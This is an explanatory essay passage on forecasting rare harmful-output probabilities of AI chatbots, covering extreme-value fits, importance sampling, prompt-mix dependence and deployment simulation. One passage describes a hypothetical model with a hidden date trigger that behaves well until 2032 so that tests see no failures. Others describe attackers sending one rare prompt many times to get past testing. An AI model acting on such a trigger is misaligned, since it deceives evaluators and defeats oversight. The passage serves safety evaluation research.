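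The forecast relies on a pattern that often holds for the largest values in big samples. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure probability of at least 0.00034, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability of at least 0.018. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are about 8 and 4, so a tenfold increase in the number of prompts halves the logarithm. If this continues, the logarithm falls to 2 for one prompt in 10,000 and to 1 for one in 100,000, which correspond to failure probabilities of about 0.14 and 0.37. A test of 1,000 prompts might well show no failures, although the first 100,000 prompts would probably include one that fails more than a third of the time. The researchers fit this pattern to the ten riskiest prompts in the test.

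They tested the method on Claude models, using prompts that asked how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. Most of the forecasts were for the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation to calculate. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits one curve to all the test prompts. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

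Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found a setting where the forecasting method does much worse. They took real prompts labeled "toxic" and forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. This can happen when the test is missing some risky kind of prompt. If one prompt in 100 million is of that kind, a test of a million prompts has a 99% chance of containing none, but ten billion uses will include about a hundred. If the model responds differently to such prompts, no formula can predict its failures on them from the prompts in the test.

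Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead of the formula, training it so that forecasts from small samples of prompts match what happens in larger ones. In a game where a model has to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 and made the worst failures less likely. This training presumably helps only with kinds of prompt that occur in the training set.

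Measuring a small failure probability for even one prompt can take thousands of replies. Angell and colleagues reduce this number by applying importance sampling to the replies instead of the prompts. They alter a model's activations to create an unsafe version, draw replies from it, and weight each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to write it relative to the unsafe version. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and about 500 were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000.

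### Whether the rate belongs to the model

Angell and colleagues also used these estimates to measure how much a prompt's wording matters. When they reworded requests without trying to trick the model, the probability of a harmful reply could change by several orders of magnitude. The weights were the same for every wording, so none of these probabilities is the failure rate of the model itself.

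An average over many prompts is no different, because it depends on the mix of prompts, as the image classifier's error rate did. Suppose a chatbot fails on 1 in 100 harmful requests and 1 in 10 million ordinary ones, and 1 prompt in 10,000 is harmful. Its overall failure rate is then about 1 in a million, as in the company's announcement. If 1 prompt in 100 is harmful, the rate rises to about 1 in 10,000.

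The weights determine how probable a failure is for each prompt, but not how often people send that prompt. In Pollock's notation, prob(F/G) needs a reference property G, and "being a use of this chatbot" barely restricts which prompts people send. "Being a use of this chatbot by its present customers" is much better, but it still covers uses with very different risks. By direct inference, someone about to send a harmful request should use the rate for such requests, 1 in 100, rather than the overall rate.

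The failure rate among actual uses is the most useful single figure for the company, which could reply that it is the real rate because it determines how many failures occur. But this rate depends on the customers as well as the chatbot, and it would be different if a hospital or a school used the same chatbot.

The mix of prompts also has to come from observation. ARC, whose researchers want to deduce a model's behavior from its weights, accepts that nobody can deduce how often people ask for homework help or relationship advice. It considers sampling prompts safe because nothing has shaped the outside world to look good to the model's developers, as training has shaped the model. This reasoning is reasonable for ordinary users, but not for people who design their prompts to get past a test.

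### Attackers and changes in use

A person who wants a chatbot to fail chooses prompts deliberately, like the criminal who sends a bank a specially built composite number. Their chance of success depends on the failure probability of the worst prompt they can find, not on the rate of one in a million over everyone's prompts. If they find a prompt that fails on average once in 10,000 tries, sending it 10,000 times gives them a 63% probability of succeeding at least once, and sending it 30,000 times gives them 95%.

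The way people use a model also changes when nobody is attacking it. OpenAI considered testing new models on WildChat, a collection of conversations that users had volunteered to share, but was concerned that these users may avoid sensitive subjects and that AI use has changed a great deal in a few years. Old conversations may therefore lead to different failures than current ones, or to the same failures at different rates.

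Hilton (2025) gives an extreme example in *Low probability estimation*. A model checks every prompt for signs of the current year, behaves well if the year is before 2032, and does something completely different from then on. Its failure rate on all the prompts people sent in 2026 could be exactly zero. Testers could put false dates into their prompts, but a capable model might detect other details that don't fit those dates.

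Hilton suggests randomizing the details that the testers can't predict, such as the name of the president, so that at least a few prompts look convincing. The failure might then have a tiny but nonzero probability under this artificial distribution, and a good estimator could detect it without anyone finding a prompt that triggers it. An audience member asked why the probability under one distribution should be relevant to prompts that an attacker chooses. Hilton replied that all training against attacks has the same difficulty, because someone has to think of plausible situations first.

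Here the number only has to be clearly above what accident would produce. Wu and Hilton therefore say that this kind of test needs a definition of failure so demanding that a model could never meet it by accident. Unlike the company's "once in a million", the number doesn't predict how often the model will fail, because nobody will ever send prompts from that distribution.

### When a stated distribution is enough

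A failure rate can still support a decision if the company specifies which prompts the rate covers. If two versions of a chatbot answer the same random sample of last month's prompts, and one fails five times as often, that is a good reason to release the other. The company only has to choose a version for customers much like last month's, so it doesn't need a rate that is independent of the prompts.

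OpenAI now does something similar before releasing a model. It takes recent conversations, has the new model write replies in place of the old ones, and estimates how often each kind of bad behavior will occur. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compares these forecasts for GPT-5.4 with what happened after its release. When a behavior's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for forecasts from a set of deliberately challenging prompts. According to The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026), the method cannot measure behaviors rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

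The forecasts work because recent conversations resemble the ones that follow, and the company can check this after release. It can also allow for change in advance. If no prompt becomes more than ten times as likely as it was in the test distribution, the failure rate can't rise by more than a factor of ten. A company that has run 10,000 tests without a failure, and has a bound of 0.0003 on the failure rate, could then plan for a rate of up to 0.003. A shop could accept that rate for wrong answers it can apologize for, but no one should accept it for a failure that could kill people.

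The factor of ten is an assumption about people, so more tests of the model won't confirm it. An attacker can easily make it false by sending one rare prompt thousands of times. It also doesn't protect against prompts that had no chance of appearing in the test, such as those from which Hilton's model will infer that it is 2032.
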